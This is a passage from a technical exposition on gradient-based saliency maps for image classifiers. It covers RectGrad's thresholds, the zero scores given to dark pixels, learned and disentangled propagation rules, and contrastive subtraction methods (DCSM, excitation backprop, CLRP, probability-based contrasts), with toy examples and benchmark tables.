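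A fixed threshold could block every signal in some layers. Kim and colleagues therefore set $\tau$ separately in each layer, to the $q$-th percentile of that layer's products. With $q=98$, only about the top 2% of units pass anything on. Finally, RectGrad multiplies the signal at each pixel by the pixel's value and sets negative results to zero, so with $\tau=0$ it gives the positive part of the product of the guided map and the input.

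They varied $q$ on ImageNet photographs of cabbage butterflies, using Inception v4. At $q=0$ the maps were incomprehensible. This makes sense because $\tau$ is then the lowest product in the layer, which is usually negative. Even inactive units pass their signals, since their product of 0 exceeds the threshold, so the rule loses both the forward mask and the clipping. Between $q=20$ and $q=80$ the maps hardly changed and looked like guided maps multiplied by the input. Kim and colleagues suggest that $\tau$ stays near zero throughout this range because most ReLU outputs are zero. Between $q=80$ and $q=90$ the maps showed the butterfly with some flowers or grass, and above $q=95$ they showed mainly the spots on its wings.

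Kim and colleagues also traced the noise through the layers of Inception v4. In the high layers, background gradients were often small, but they grew as the backward pass multiplied them by more weights. RectGrad removes these small gradients at every layer, before they can grow. Thresholding only the finished plain gradient map, after the noise has grown, did not produce equally clean pictures.

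### Results on CIFAR-10

Kim and colleagues compared the maps numerically using the remove-and-retrain test ROAR, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels, and its counterpart KAR, which replaces the lowest-scoring ones. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained three networks for each fraction. A good map should make accuracy fall quickly in ROAR and slowly in KAR. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for ROAR and the area over it for KAR, so lower is better in both columns.

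| | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Plain gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

RectGrad has the best score in both columns, but little of its ROAR gain comes from the threshold. Multiplying the plain gradient by the input already improves the plain gradient's ROAR score by 0.0160, compared with 0.0183 for RectGrad. The KAR result is more impressive. The comparison doesn't include guided backpropagation times the input, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from raising $\tau$ above zero.

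Like the occlusion tests, neither ROAR nor KAR checks class-sensitivity here, since CIFAR-10 images show one main object each.

### Dark pixels get a score of zero

The final multiplication by the input can also hide important black pixels, as Brocki and Chung (2020) show in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*. They pasted a black box onto 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a small network that detected it with 99.8% accuracy. Only the box distinguished the two groups, so a good map should highlight it. RectGrad gave every pixel in the box a score of zero because it multiplies by the pixel's value, which is 0 for black.

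Centring the pixel values on zero, as is done for many ImageNet networks, doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying by the input then suppresses medium grey instead of black. Brocki and Chung show that this hides parts of great grey owls, and they recommend leaving the multiplication out.

The product can be justified if we want to know how the image differs from an all-zero baseline. A black box in the image doesn't differ from a black baseline, so its contribution in that sense is zero. But the map would mislead someone who wants to know what the network detected.

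### Does a higher threshold make the map class-sensitive?

Kim and colleagues claim that RectGrad overcomes the class-insensitivity of guided backpropagation. They point out that the image-recovery theorem of Nie, Zhang and Patel assumes normally distributed signals, while RectGrad's threshold depends on a product that isn't normally distributed. But a theorem's conclusion can still hold when its assumptions fail, and the later theorem by Zheng and colleagues covers RectGrad too.

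They also altered photographs slightly to change the network's prediction, as Nie and colleagues did with the panda, and found that many RectGrad maps changed a lot. This test has the same weakness as before, since the image changes along with the class. RectGrad maps may also change for reasons unrelated to the class, because when only 2% of units pass a signal, a slight change in the activations can replace some of these units with others.

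In the two-pixel network from earlier, a higher threshold helps somewhat. The right pixel is evidence against the cat, but with two hidden layers the guided "cat" map is (5, 4). Suppose we let only the unit with the largest product pass in each layer. The signal (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), and the weights turn it into (2, 1). The threshold then cuts this to (2, 0), which gives the map (4, 2) before we multiply by the input. The "dog" map is (2, 4), so the two maps differ more clearly than the guided ones. The threshold removes the weaker signal, which would otherwise make the maps more alike at each layer.

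The right pixel still has a positive score in the "cat" map. Its negative effect ran through the unit with the signal −1, which any threshold $\tau \ge 0$ blocks. Raising $\tau$ can only remove more positive signals.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested on a trained VGG-16 whether this loss matters. They compared each method that passes only positive signals with a version that also passes negative ones. For guided backpropagation, that version is simply the plain gradient. For RectGrad, it is a rule that compares the absolute value of the product with the threshold:

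$$\mathbb{1}[\,|a\cdot g|>\tau\,]\cdot g$$

They used the pointing game on VOC 2007 photographs with several object classes, and added a restricted version to separate class-sensitivity from localisation. In the restricted game, they computed only the map for the class with the highest logit and scored it against every object class in the photograph. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, a perfect method hits both animals in the ordinary game but only one in the restricted game, while a method that always points at the dog hits one in either game. A class-sensitive method should therefore score lower in the restricted game than in the ordinary one.

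Khakzar and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between edge patterns in the maps for the most and least likely classes. The table gives pointing scores in per cent.

| | Ordinary game | Restricted game | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 48.7 | 47.5 | 0.99 |
| Plain gradient | 52.7 | 45.1 | 0.44 |
| RectGrad | 51.2 | 50.0 | 0.99 |
| RectGrad with absolute values | 59.5 | 53.8 | 0.72 |
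| Grad-CAM | 74.1 | 48.9 | 0.03 |

RectGrad behaves much like guided backpropagation here. Its score drops by only 1.2 points in the restricted game, and its maps for the two classes are almost the same. The absolute-value version, which lets strong negative signals through, lowers the correlation between the maps to 0.72 and raises the ordinary pointing score by more than eight points. It also responds to weight randomisation, while RectGrad doesn't. Zheng and colleagues, comparing maps by eye, also found that RectGrad's looked much like guided maps when they set the threshold at the 90th percentile and left out the final multiplication.

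Kim and colleagues had considered and rejected the absolute-value rule. Suppose four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and top gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. Their products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad keeps the second, which raises the logit most, whereas the absolute-value rule keeps the third, which lowers it most. Kim and colleagues thought it illogical to explain a class by a unit that counts against it. In their sample pictures, using absolute values in every layer but the last also highlighted more background. But if we want to know which pixels favour one class over another, the third unit is the most informative of the four. Khakzar and colleagues' measurements support keeping it.

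They found that discarding signs also makes maps less class-sensitive in Grad-CAM, which doesn't change the backward rule at a ReLU. When they took absolute values before adding up the feature maps, so that nothing could cancel, the correlation between classes rose from 0.03 to 0.69.

The plain gradient keeps negative signals, but Khakzar and colleagues note that its maps for different classes still looked alike in many photographs. Its pointing score is also far below Grad-CAM's.

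### Learning the rule for each image

If no fixed rule selects the right signals, we could try to learn one. In *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020) put adjustable factors into the backward pass at the activation functions and tune them separately for each image. They turn the resulting attribution map into two masks, one hiding the pixels that seem to support the target class and the other hiding those that seem to oppose it, and run the masked images through the network. The aim is to find factors for which the first mask lowers the class score and the second raises it, while both hide as little as possible. Processing an ImageNet-sized image with VGG-16 takes about three seconds.

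Adjustable factors can take values between 0 and 1. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* argues for such partial gates using the score $\text{ReLU}(w_1^Tx)+\text{ReLU}(w_2^Tx)$. If $w_1^Tx$ is 2 and $w_2^Tx$ is −0.1, the plain gradient contains $w_1$ but not $w_2$, even if the two filters detect parts of the same object. A gate that follows the cumulative normal distribution would keep 98% of $w_1$ and 46% of $w_2$.

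Disentangled Masked Backpropagation, by Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, learns partial gates too, but uses them to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Once the forward masks are fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function of the image, apart from constant terms that the method also takes into account. The logit is then a sum over all paths from a pixel to the output. Ruiz and colleagues give each filter, at each position in the feature map, a mask value $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. They run one backward pass that multiplies the signal by $\sigma$ and another that multiplies it by $1-\sigma$, and so split the logit $y$ into three parts:

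$$y=y^{+}+y^{-}+y^{\sim}$$

The part $y^{+}$ comes from the pass with $\sigma$, and $y^{-}$ from the pass with $1-\sigma$. The remainder, $y^{\sim}$, is called the nuisance part. A path through two units with mask values 0.9 and 0.8 contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of its strength to $y^{+}$ and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% to $y^{-}$. The other 26% goes to the nuisance part. The method searches for the mask values that minimise

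$$y^{-}-y^{+}+|y^{\sim}|$$

This makes the positive part as large as possible and the negative part as far below zero as possible, and keeps the nuisance part near zero. The final map is the sum of the two backward signals, multiplied by the input.

In the two-pixel network with two hidden layers, let the first unit of each layer have $\sigma=1$ and the second $\sigma=0$. These values are illustrative, not the exact optimum. For "cat", the pass with $\sigma$ gives (4, 2), as the strict threshold did. The pass with $1-\sigma$ gives (−2, −4), and the sum is (2, −2). The right pixel now correctly has a negative score, because the second pass includes the evidence that RectGrad discards.

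The objective doesn't guarantee that the nuisance part is irrelevant. It penalises only the total $y^{\sim}$, so large positive and negative contributions from different pixels can cancel out. It also rewards opposing parts simply for being large. The solution can also depend on the starting values. Ruiz and colleagues sometimes got worse results from random ones, so they derive theirs from the signs of the gradients.

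The search takes 200 steps, or about 20 seconds per image on the graphics card used, whereas guided backpropagation needs one backward pass.

### Results on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet

Ruiz and colleagues evaluated the maps with an insertion score. They started from a blurred photograph, restored its pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and recorded the probability of the target class as they went. The score is the area under the resulting probability curve. For VOC 2012, they added a complementary score that restores the lowest-scoring pixels first and records the probabilities of the other classes in the photograph. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, a good "dog" map gives the cat's pixels the lowest scores, so the probability of "cat" should rise early. Higher is better for both scores. Ruiz and colleagues multiplied the gradient-based maps, including the guided ones, by the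 input.

| | VOC, VGG-16: insertion / complementary | VOC, ResNet-50: insertion / complementary | ImageNet, VGG-16: insertion | ImageNet, ResNet-50: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.32 / 0.06 | 0.39 / 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Yang and colleagues' learned rules | 0.40 / 0.07 | 0.40 / 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 / 0.13 | 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
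| Disentangled Masked Backpropagation | 0.57 / 0.16 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The learned masks beat guided backpropagation in every column. Their advantage over Grad-CAM is large for insertion on VOC but only 0.01 for the complementary score with ResNet-50, and Grad-CAM does better on ImageNet with VGG-16. The comparison did not include RectGrad.

The complementary score is the most relevant here because it tests whether a map separates two classes in the same photograph. Ruiz and colleagues also tried simpler objectives. Maximising only $y^{+}$ gave a complementary score of 0.06 on VOC with VGG-16, as low as for guided backpropagation. Including $y^{-}$ in the objective tripled it to 0.18, although the insertion score fell from 0.62 to 0.51. With ResNet-50, the same change raised the complementary score from 0.15 to 0.22 without lowering the insertion score. The full objective, which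 also penalises the nuisance part, gave complementary scores of 0.16 with VGG-16 and 0.22 with ResNet-50.

This agrees with Khakzar and colleagues' finding, reached by a different method, that much of the class information is in the negative signals. Neither score measures localisation directly, though. Ruiz and colleagues chose not to compare their maps with boxes around objects because people and networks may rely on different pixels, so their results don't show how often the highest scores fall on the right object.

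## Comparing one class with the others

The guided maps for "dog" and "cat" in the same photograph look almost the same. If each map contains the same picture of the scene plus a faint trace of its own class, subtracting one from the other would remove the picture and keep the trace. Some researchers subtract the finished maps. Others compare the classes at the output and start the backward pass from a signal such as "dog minus cat". The two procedures give the same result for many backward rules, but not for guided backpropagation.

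### Distinct class-specific saliency maps

*DCSM* (Shimoda and Yanai, 2016) built a subtraction method around guided backpropagation. It was designed for weakly supervised segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of a photograph with a class after training only on labels for whole photographs, such as "dog, sofa". Such labels are much cheaper than hand-drawn outlines. In the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, an obvious starting point, the map for each class tended to highlight every kind of object in the photograph.

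Shimoda and Yanai fine-tuned a VGG-16, already trained on ImageNet, on 10,582 photographs with labels for the 20 PASCAL VOC classes. They replaced the softmax, whose class probabilities must sum to one, with a separate sigmoid for each class, so "dog" and "sofa" can both get a probability near 1. They also converted the fully connected layers to equivalent convolutional ones so the network could accept photographs of different sizes.

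For each class that the network detects, the method computes the derivatives of the class score with the guided rule. It stops at intermediate layers instead of continuing to the pixels, because the feature maps there are expected to retain more information about what the objects are. An intermediate layer has hundreds of channels, so the method keeps the largest absolute derivative across them at each position, then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph. Let $M_i^c(x,y)$ be the result for layer $i$ and class $c$.

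These maps still overlap for different classes, so the next step compares them pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde M_i^c(x,y)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\max\big(0,\;M_i^c(x,y)-M_i^{c'}(x,y)\big)$$

The sum runs over the other candidate classes. The candidates are the classes with a score above 0.5, plus the next most likely ones if fewer than three pass this threshold. Suppose that at some pixel the maps for "dog", "cat" and "sofa" have the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The new value for "dog" is (0.9 − 0.7) + (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.5. The new value for "cat" is 0.1, because it exceeds only "sofa", and the new value for "sofa" is zero, because it exceeds neither.

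Shimoda and Yanai then average the maps over layers from the third, fourth and fifth blocks of VGG-16, and over several sizes of the input photograph. Because the network has no "background" class, they estimate a background map from the maps of the detected classes. Finally, they apply a conditional random field, which labels all pixels together by balancing each pixel's class scores against a penalty for giving different labels to nearby pixels of similar colour. The procedure takes about 0.3 seconds per photograph on a graphics card.

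### What the segmentation scores tell us

The usual score for this task is intersection over union with the hand-drawn regions, averaged over the classes. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Shimoda and Yanai reached 44.1%, while maps from Simonyan and colleagues' method reached 33.8% with the same kind of conditional random field. Both figures use the best value of a constant that controls how the map scores are scaled. Shimoda and Yanai's method also beat the other weakly supervised methods in their comparison by 2.1 points on the validation set and 4.5 on the test set, although some of those methods trained on about 700,000 more images.

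Later methods score higher. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports 60.12% and 58.43% on PASCAL VOC for class maps taken from a baseline classifier, and complete segmentation systems now exceed 70%.

The 10.3-point gap between 44.1% and 33.8% combines the effects of at least four changes. The older maps use the plain gradient, carry it back to the pixels, use one image size and involve no subtraction. The gap therefore does not measure the effect of subtraction or guided backpropagation alone, so Shimoda and Yanai also varied the parts of their method separately.

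Guided backpropagation gave better segmentations than ordinary backpropagation. Another test varied the minimum number of candidate classes, with zero meaning no subtraction. Subtraction improved the score at every nonzero setting, and a minimum of four classes worked best, although three was used elsewhere to save computation. The fourth block of layers was the best single block, but combining the third, fourth and fifth gave a better score.

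Guided backpropagation and subtraction both seem to help. But the comparisons change one part at a time, so they don't show whether guided backpropagation would still have an advantage without subtraction. Shimoda and Yanai chose guided backpropagation because its maps contain less noise.

Segmentation scores are also an indirect test of class-sensitivity. Many photographs contain only one of the 20 classes, and for those the score depends mostly on how well the map covers the object and how well the conditional random field finds its boundary. Example pictures with three or more kinds of object give more direct evidence. In these, all the subtracted maps except one for "chair" fell on the right object.

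The subtraction also depends on the classifier. If the network doesn't recognise the cat beside the dog, "cat" may not become a candidate, and the subtraction then won't remove the cat from the dog's map. The network's multi-label predictions were 85.2% accurate. The code Shimoda and Yanai released for the Caffe library differs in some details of the calculation from the version they used in the experiments.

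### How two clipped maps can restore a gradient

The two-pixel network from earlier shows why subtraction can work at all. With one hidden layer, the guided map is (2, 1) for "cat" and (1, 2) for "dog". Their difference is

$$(2,1)-(1,2)=(1,-1),$$

which is exactly the plain gradient map for "cat". With three hidden layers, the guided maps are (14, 13) and (13, 14), and the difference is again (1, −1). Either map alone gives the right pixel a positive score, but the two together still contain the correct sign.

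To see why, let $v$ be the top gradient for "cat" at the highest ReLUs, which here is (1, −1). The dog logit is the exact opposite of the cat logit, so its top gradient is $-v$. Clipping $v$ keeps its positive part. Clipping $-v$ keeps what was the negative part of $v$, with the sign reversed. Subtracting the second from the first restores the original signal:

$$\text{clip}(v)-\text{clip}(-v)=(1,0)-(0,1)=(1,-1)=v$$

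All the weights further down are positive, so no new negative values appear and the guided rule clips nothing more. Both signals go through the same multiplications, so the difference between the finished maps is the map we would get by sending $v$ itself back to the pixels.

This argument holds only if the logits are opposites and clipping acts only at the top layer. But in a trained network, classes such as "dog" and "cat" usually share some evidence, and negative weights make the rule clip again at many layers.

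A small change to the toy network shows what happens when only the second condition fails. The network now has two hidden layers. The first is unchanged, with outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the second computes $a_1=2h_1+h_2$ and $a_2=-h_1+2h_2$, followed by ReLUs. The guided map is now (5, 4) for "cat" and (2, 4) for "dog", because the negative weight causes a further clipping in the backward pass for "dog". The difference is (3, 0), while the plain gradient for "cat" is (5, 1). Subtraction still favours the left pixel, but it no longer gives the gradient and loses the right pixel's small positive effect.

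Taking absolute values makes the plain gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" in the original toy network identical, so subtracting one from the other would leave nothing. The guided maps still differ because clipping has already given them different magnitudes. Shimoda and Yanai take absolute values before they subtract, which may be another reason the guided rule worked better for them. They didn't test this, and the effect should be weaker for real classes, whose logits are rarely exact opposites.

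Subtraction is also sensitive to the overall strength of the maps. If the dog map in the three-layer network were 10% stronger, it would be (14.3, 15.4), and subtracting it from the cat map (14, 13) would give (−0.3, −2.4). Setting negative values to zero would then leave nothing of the cat map. The more alike two maps are, the smaller the difference in strength that can ruin the comparison.

Stopping the backward pass at an intermediate layer, as Shimoda and Yanai do, may leave a proportionally larger difference between the guided maps for different classes, since the maps in the toy network become more alike with every layer the pass goes through. It probably won't help much in a trained network, though, because Rebuffi and colleagues found that guided maps for the most and least likely classes were almost perfectly correlated at every layer they tested.

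### An opposite for every class

Zhang and colleagues compare a class with an artificial opposite instead of with other real classes. Their method, excitation backpropagation, uses the $z^+$ rule, which they describe as a random walk. The walk starts at the chosen output and moves at each step to one of the units below, with a probability proportional to that unit's positive contribution. A unit's relevance is the probability that the walk passes through it.

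For the output "elephant", the contrastive method adds a virtual output "non-elephant" whose weights have the opposite sign. Suppose that three units in the layer below each have an activation of 1, and their weights to "elephant" are 3, 1 and −2. Only positive weights pass on relevance, so the three units receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0 from the elephant output, and 0, 0 and 1 from the non-elephant output. The contrastive signal is the difference, (0.75, 0.25, −1).

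Zhang and colleagues send this signal through the rest of the network and set negative scores in the final map to zero. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary "elephant" map did not suppress the zebra, while the contrastive map highlighted the elephant much more clearly.

They need only one backward pass for this. Write $P_0$ for the starting signal, $P_1$ for the matrix that carries it through the top layer, $\bar P_1$ for the corresponding matrix of the virtual opposites, and $P_2,\dots,P_{n-1}$ for the matrices of the layers below. The difference between the two maps is

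$$P_0P_1P_2\cdots P_{n-1}-P_0\bar P_1P_2\cdots P_{n-1}=P_0\,(P_1-\bar P_1)\,P_2\cdots P_{n-1}$$

Subtracting two finished maps gives the same result as subtracting near the output and then carrying the difference down through the network. This holds because the backward rule is linear, meaning that it multiplies the signal by matrices that depend on the photograph but not on the signal itself.

The rule also gives both maps the same total before the subtraction, which avoids the mismatch in strength described above. When Zhang and colleagues left out the normalisation at each unit, the contrastive maps located objects much less accurately. Normalising only the finished maps restored only some of the accuracy.

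### Subtracting before or after the backward pass

Guided backpropagation isn't linear, because what it clips depends on the signal. For example, we can start the backward pass in the two-pixel network from "cat minus dog". The cat logit is $a_1-a_2$ and the dog logit is $a_2-a_1$, so their difference is $2a_1-2a_2$ and the top gradient is (2, −2). The guided rule clips this to (2, 0), and multiplying by the weights of the single hidden layer gives (4, 2).

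| Procedure, one hidden layer | Map |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation from "cat" | (2, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation from "cat minus dog" | (4, 2) |
| Guided "cat" map minus guided "dog" map | (1, −1) |
| Plain gradient from "cat" | (1, −1) |

The second map is exactly twice the first, so the comparison with "dog" has only made the picture brighter. This always happens when the two logits are opposites, because "cat minus dog" then equals twice "cat", and doubling a signal doesn't change which of its values are negative.

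A contrastive starting signal has a larger effect when the classes share evidence. Let the cat logit be $3a_1+2a_2$ and the dog logit $2a_1+3a_2$. The two guided maps are (8, 7) and (7, 8), which would be hard to tell apart as pictures. If we start from "cat minus dog", the shared evidence cancels before any clipping, the top gradient is (1, −1), and the guided map is (2, 1). The right pixel's share of the map falls from 47% to 33%, but its score is still positive even though raising that pixel lowers the cat logit relative to the dog logit. Subtracting the finished maps instead gives (1, −1), with the correct sign for that pixel.

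Comparing two classes at the start of the backward pass can remove evidence that their logits share, but the guided rule still clips the resulting signal. Comparing them at the end keeps evidence from both classes, but requires a second backward pass and matching the strengths of the two maps.

Zhang and colleagues tested the second order on a trained network. They call the method "Deconv" but say they used the improved version from Springenberg and colleagues' 2015 paper, which is presumably guided backpropagation. They computed one map for a class and one for its virtual opposite, scaled both to the same total, and subtracted the second from the first. This raised the pointing accuracy on difficult VOC photographs from 49.4% to 67.7%.

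The improvement is strong evidence that these maps contain class information that a viewer would miss. Contrasting the logits at the start could not have produced it, because the virtual opposite's logit is exactly the negative of the class's, so the difference would be twice the original logit. Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting plain gradient maps. They had taken absolute values, so the maps for a class and its opposite were identical, and the result was zero everywhere, as in the toy network.

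### Contrastive relevance propagation

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied the same idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. They first checked whether ordinary relevance maps depend on the class. For AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, they computed maps for the three most likely classes of each photograph, and one more for a random selection of ten classes from the top hundred. The maps for a given photograph and network were almost identical, even for the random selection.

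Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity of maps across classes to the forward masks and pooling switches, which allow the same units to receive relevance for every class. This explanation is incomplete because those units may still receive very different amounts for different classes. Gu and colleagues also apply it to the plain gradient, which uses the same masks and switches, but the plain gradient's maps changed greatly with the class in experiments by Nie, Zhang and Patel. The rank-one theorem of Sixt and colleagues better explains why the amounts become alike under the $z^+$ rule.

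Their remedy computes the relevance map $R$ for the target class and a second map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for an opposite concept, and keeps the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}}=\max(0,\;R-R_{\text{dual}})$$

Gu and colleagues build the opposite concept in two ways. CLRP1 divides the target's score equally among all the other classes, so "non-zebra" means every class except "zebra". CLRP2 reverses the sign of the target's weights in the last layer, as Zhang and colleagues do. Relevance propagation preserves the total at each layer, so $R$ and $R_{\text{dual}}$ both add up to the same score. Gu and colleagues regard this as an advantage over rescaling two maps by their maximum, which a single noisy pixel can determine.

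In photographs with both zebras and elephants, the ordinary relevance maps for each class showed both animals, whereas each contrastive map showed only the animal of its class. Gu and colleagues report that in their larger collection of such photographs, maps for different classes always differed, but that the maps didn't always make sense to a person and remained similar for closely related classes.

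CLRP2 can also compare units inside the network, because any unit's incoming weights can be reversed. For a photograph of a toyshop, Gu and colleagues chose eight active units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The ordinary maps were nearly the same for all eight, but the contrastive maps highlighted different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. They then covered the highest-scoring patch for each unit and measured the effect on all eight. The largest drop was usually in the unit whose map was used to choose the patch, although two units shared a patch. This test is better than most because it checks whether the patch matters more for one unit than for the others.

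### Guided backpropagation in the same experiments

Guided backpropagation did better than Gu and colleagues' own method in part of their evaluation, although they call guided maps non-discriminative. For each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, they computed a map for the true class, replaced a patch of 9 × 9 pixels around the highest score with average pixel values, and measured how far the logit of the true class fell. A larger drop means that the patch had more influence on the logit.

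| Average drop in the logit | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| Ordinary relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The contrastive maps had the largest drops on AlexNet, but guided backpropagation had clearly larger drops than they did on VGG-16. A stricter form of the pointing game, which requires all the strongest pixels to lie inside the object's box, gave a similar result. Guided backpropagation was more accurate than the contrastive methods on VGG-16 when only a few pixels remained above the threshold.

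Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a measure of how well a map separates classes, but this measure has the same weakness as other occlusion tests on photographs with one main object. To measure class separation, the test would have to compare the drop in the target logit with the drops in other logits, as the toyshop experiment did for hidden units. The table does support the claim that the peak of a guided map tends to fall on a spot that affects the network's output.

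Contrast also improves the result less here than you would expect from the pictures of zebras and elephants. In VGG-16, subtracting the opposite map raised the drop from 0.371 to at most 0.391. This would make sense if the subtraction mainly removes other objects, since a photograph with a single object has few others to remove.

### Starting from the probability

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), argue for starting backpropagation from a class's probability instead of its logit, because the probability combines evidence for that class with evidence against the others, which is often what people want. Someone who asks why the network labeled a photograph of a seabird "northern fulmar" probably wants to know why the label wasn't "black-footed albatross". The bird's whole body may raise both logits, and a map for either one would then highlight the whole bird.

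They support this with a linear model. Let the logit for class $t$ be the sum of $w_i^t x_i$ over the features $x_i$, so that feature $i$ gets the attribution $w_i^t x_i$. If we add the same number $\delta$ to feature $i$'s weight in every class, all the logits change by $\delta x_i$ and the softmax probabilities stay the same. But the feature's attribution for every class also changes by $\delta x_i$, so we can make it as large as we like. The difference between two classes' attributions doesn't change, so it describes the model's choice better.

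With more than two classes, we have to decide how much each of the others should count. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "fox", and let $\phi$ with a subscript stand for the finished map of a class. Wang and Wang compare three versions of the "dog" map:

$$\text{mean:}\quad \phi_{\text{dog}}-\tfrac12\phi_{\text{cat}}-\tfrac12\phi_{\text{fox}}$$

$$\text{max:}\quad \phi_{\text{dog}}-\phi_{\text{cat}}$$

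$$\text{weighted:}\quad \phi_{\text{dog}}-0.75\,\phi_{\text{cat}}-0.25\,\phi_{\text{fox}}$$

The mean version has little effect when there are many classes. In a network for 200 bird species, each of the other species gets a weight of 1/199 and their maps partly cancel out, so the result looks almost like the original map. The max version compares the target only with the most likely other class, so it always gives the two most likely classes exactly opposite maps. Wang and Wang propose the weighted version, which weights each of the other classes by its share of the probability not assigned to the target. Here "cat" has 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, so its weight is 0.75.

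For the plain gradient, there is no need to compute a map for every class. The derivative of the softmax gives

$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla y_s\Big),\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

where $y$ stands for the logits and $p$ for the probabilities. The expression in the large brackets is the weighted contrast, and the factor in front only changes its strength. Starting one backward pass from the probability therefore produces the weighted contrast for the whole set of classes. Wang and Wang prove that the two orders agree for linear backward rules in general: we can weight and subtract the signals at any layer, or wait until the maps are finished.

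Guided backpropagation doesn't meet the condition, so starting it from the probability doesn't give the weighted contrast of the guided maps. In the two-pixel network with one hidden layer, the cat logit is 1, the dog logit is −1 and the probability of "cat" is 0.88. A guided backward pass from this probability gives about (0.42, 0.21), a dimmer version of the earlier cat map (2, 1). The weighted contrast of the finished maps is (1, −1), because "dog" is the only other class. A user who adds a softmax layer and keeps the guided rule may therefore see little change, and might wrongly conclude that the two classes depend on the same pixels.

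Wang and Wang also warn that software can obscure the choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability. PyTorch classifiers usually output logits, so libraries such as Captum and TorchRay often explain the logit even for methods designed for the probability.

### Do the contrastive maps affect the decision?

Wang and Wang tested their method mainly with the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and linear approximation, which multiplies a late layer's activations by their gradients. In one experiment, they changed every pixel of the ImageNet validation photographs by a tiny amount, in the direction of the sign of a map for the target class. Across nine networks, the weighted contrast raised accuracy and the target class's probability more than the other versions did. The ordinary gradient raised the target class's logit, but this didn't reliably lead to more correct answers, because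 other logits can rise too.

In another experiment, they used photographs of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions with positive scores in a map, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. They measured the share of the top two classes' combined probability that went to each class. Keeping a class's positive regions should raise its share, and keeping its negative regions should lower it.

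*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the bird experiment with its own code. The table shows the average share of the second most likely class for Grad-CAM in both papers.

| | Unblurred | Positive regions, from logit | Positive regions, from probability | Negative regions, from logit | Negative regions, from probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
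| Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With maps from the logit, the second class's share rises from 0.29 to about 0.4, instead of falling, when only the regions that supposedly count against it remain. With maps from the probability, the share moves in the expected direction in both columns. The two papers agree closely, although Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map to make the comparison fairer.

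While reproducing Wang and Wang's work, Eriksson and colleagues found an error in the equation for changing the pixels, and learned from Wang and Wang that the limit on the change had been three times the published value. In all the examples Eriksson and colleagues show, the ordinary Grad-CAM maps had larger negative areas than positive ones, while Wang and Wang had reported the opposite. They suspect the two groups drew the maps differently, but the original paper didn't describe this step in enough detail to check.

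Eriksson and colleagues also point out that the result is unsurprising, since a map that starts from the probability should do better when the test measures the probability. The experiments confirm that the contrast finds regions that affect the choice between two classes, but they don't show that it finds objects. Wang and Wang themselves conclude that maps from the logit localise better and that maps from the probability bring out differences between classes, so which to use depends on what we want to know. The evidence that separates two similar birds, for example, may be a small patch on the head rather than the whole animal.

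The contrast also adds little when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on photographs where the second class had a probability below 0.1. The first class's share was 0.985 before blurring. Keeping its positive regions gave a share of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. The negative regions still differed somewhat, giving 0.442 with the ordinary map and 0.351 with the contrastive one.

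They offer two reasons for this. First, when no other class stands out, the weighted sum covers many unlikely classes whose maps tend to cancel each other out. Second, a class's map tends to be stronger when its logit is higher. For plain gradient maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they estimate a dominant class's map is about three to four times as strong as the others, so subtracting the others changes it little. They suggest normalising each class's map before weighting it, much as Zhang and colleagues scaled the "Deconv" maps to the same total before subtracting them.

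## Guided Grad-CAM: multiplying by a coarse class map

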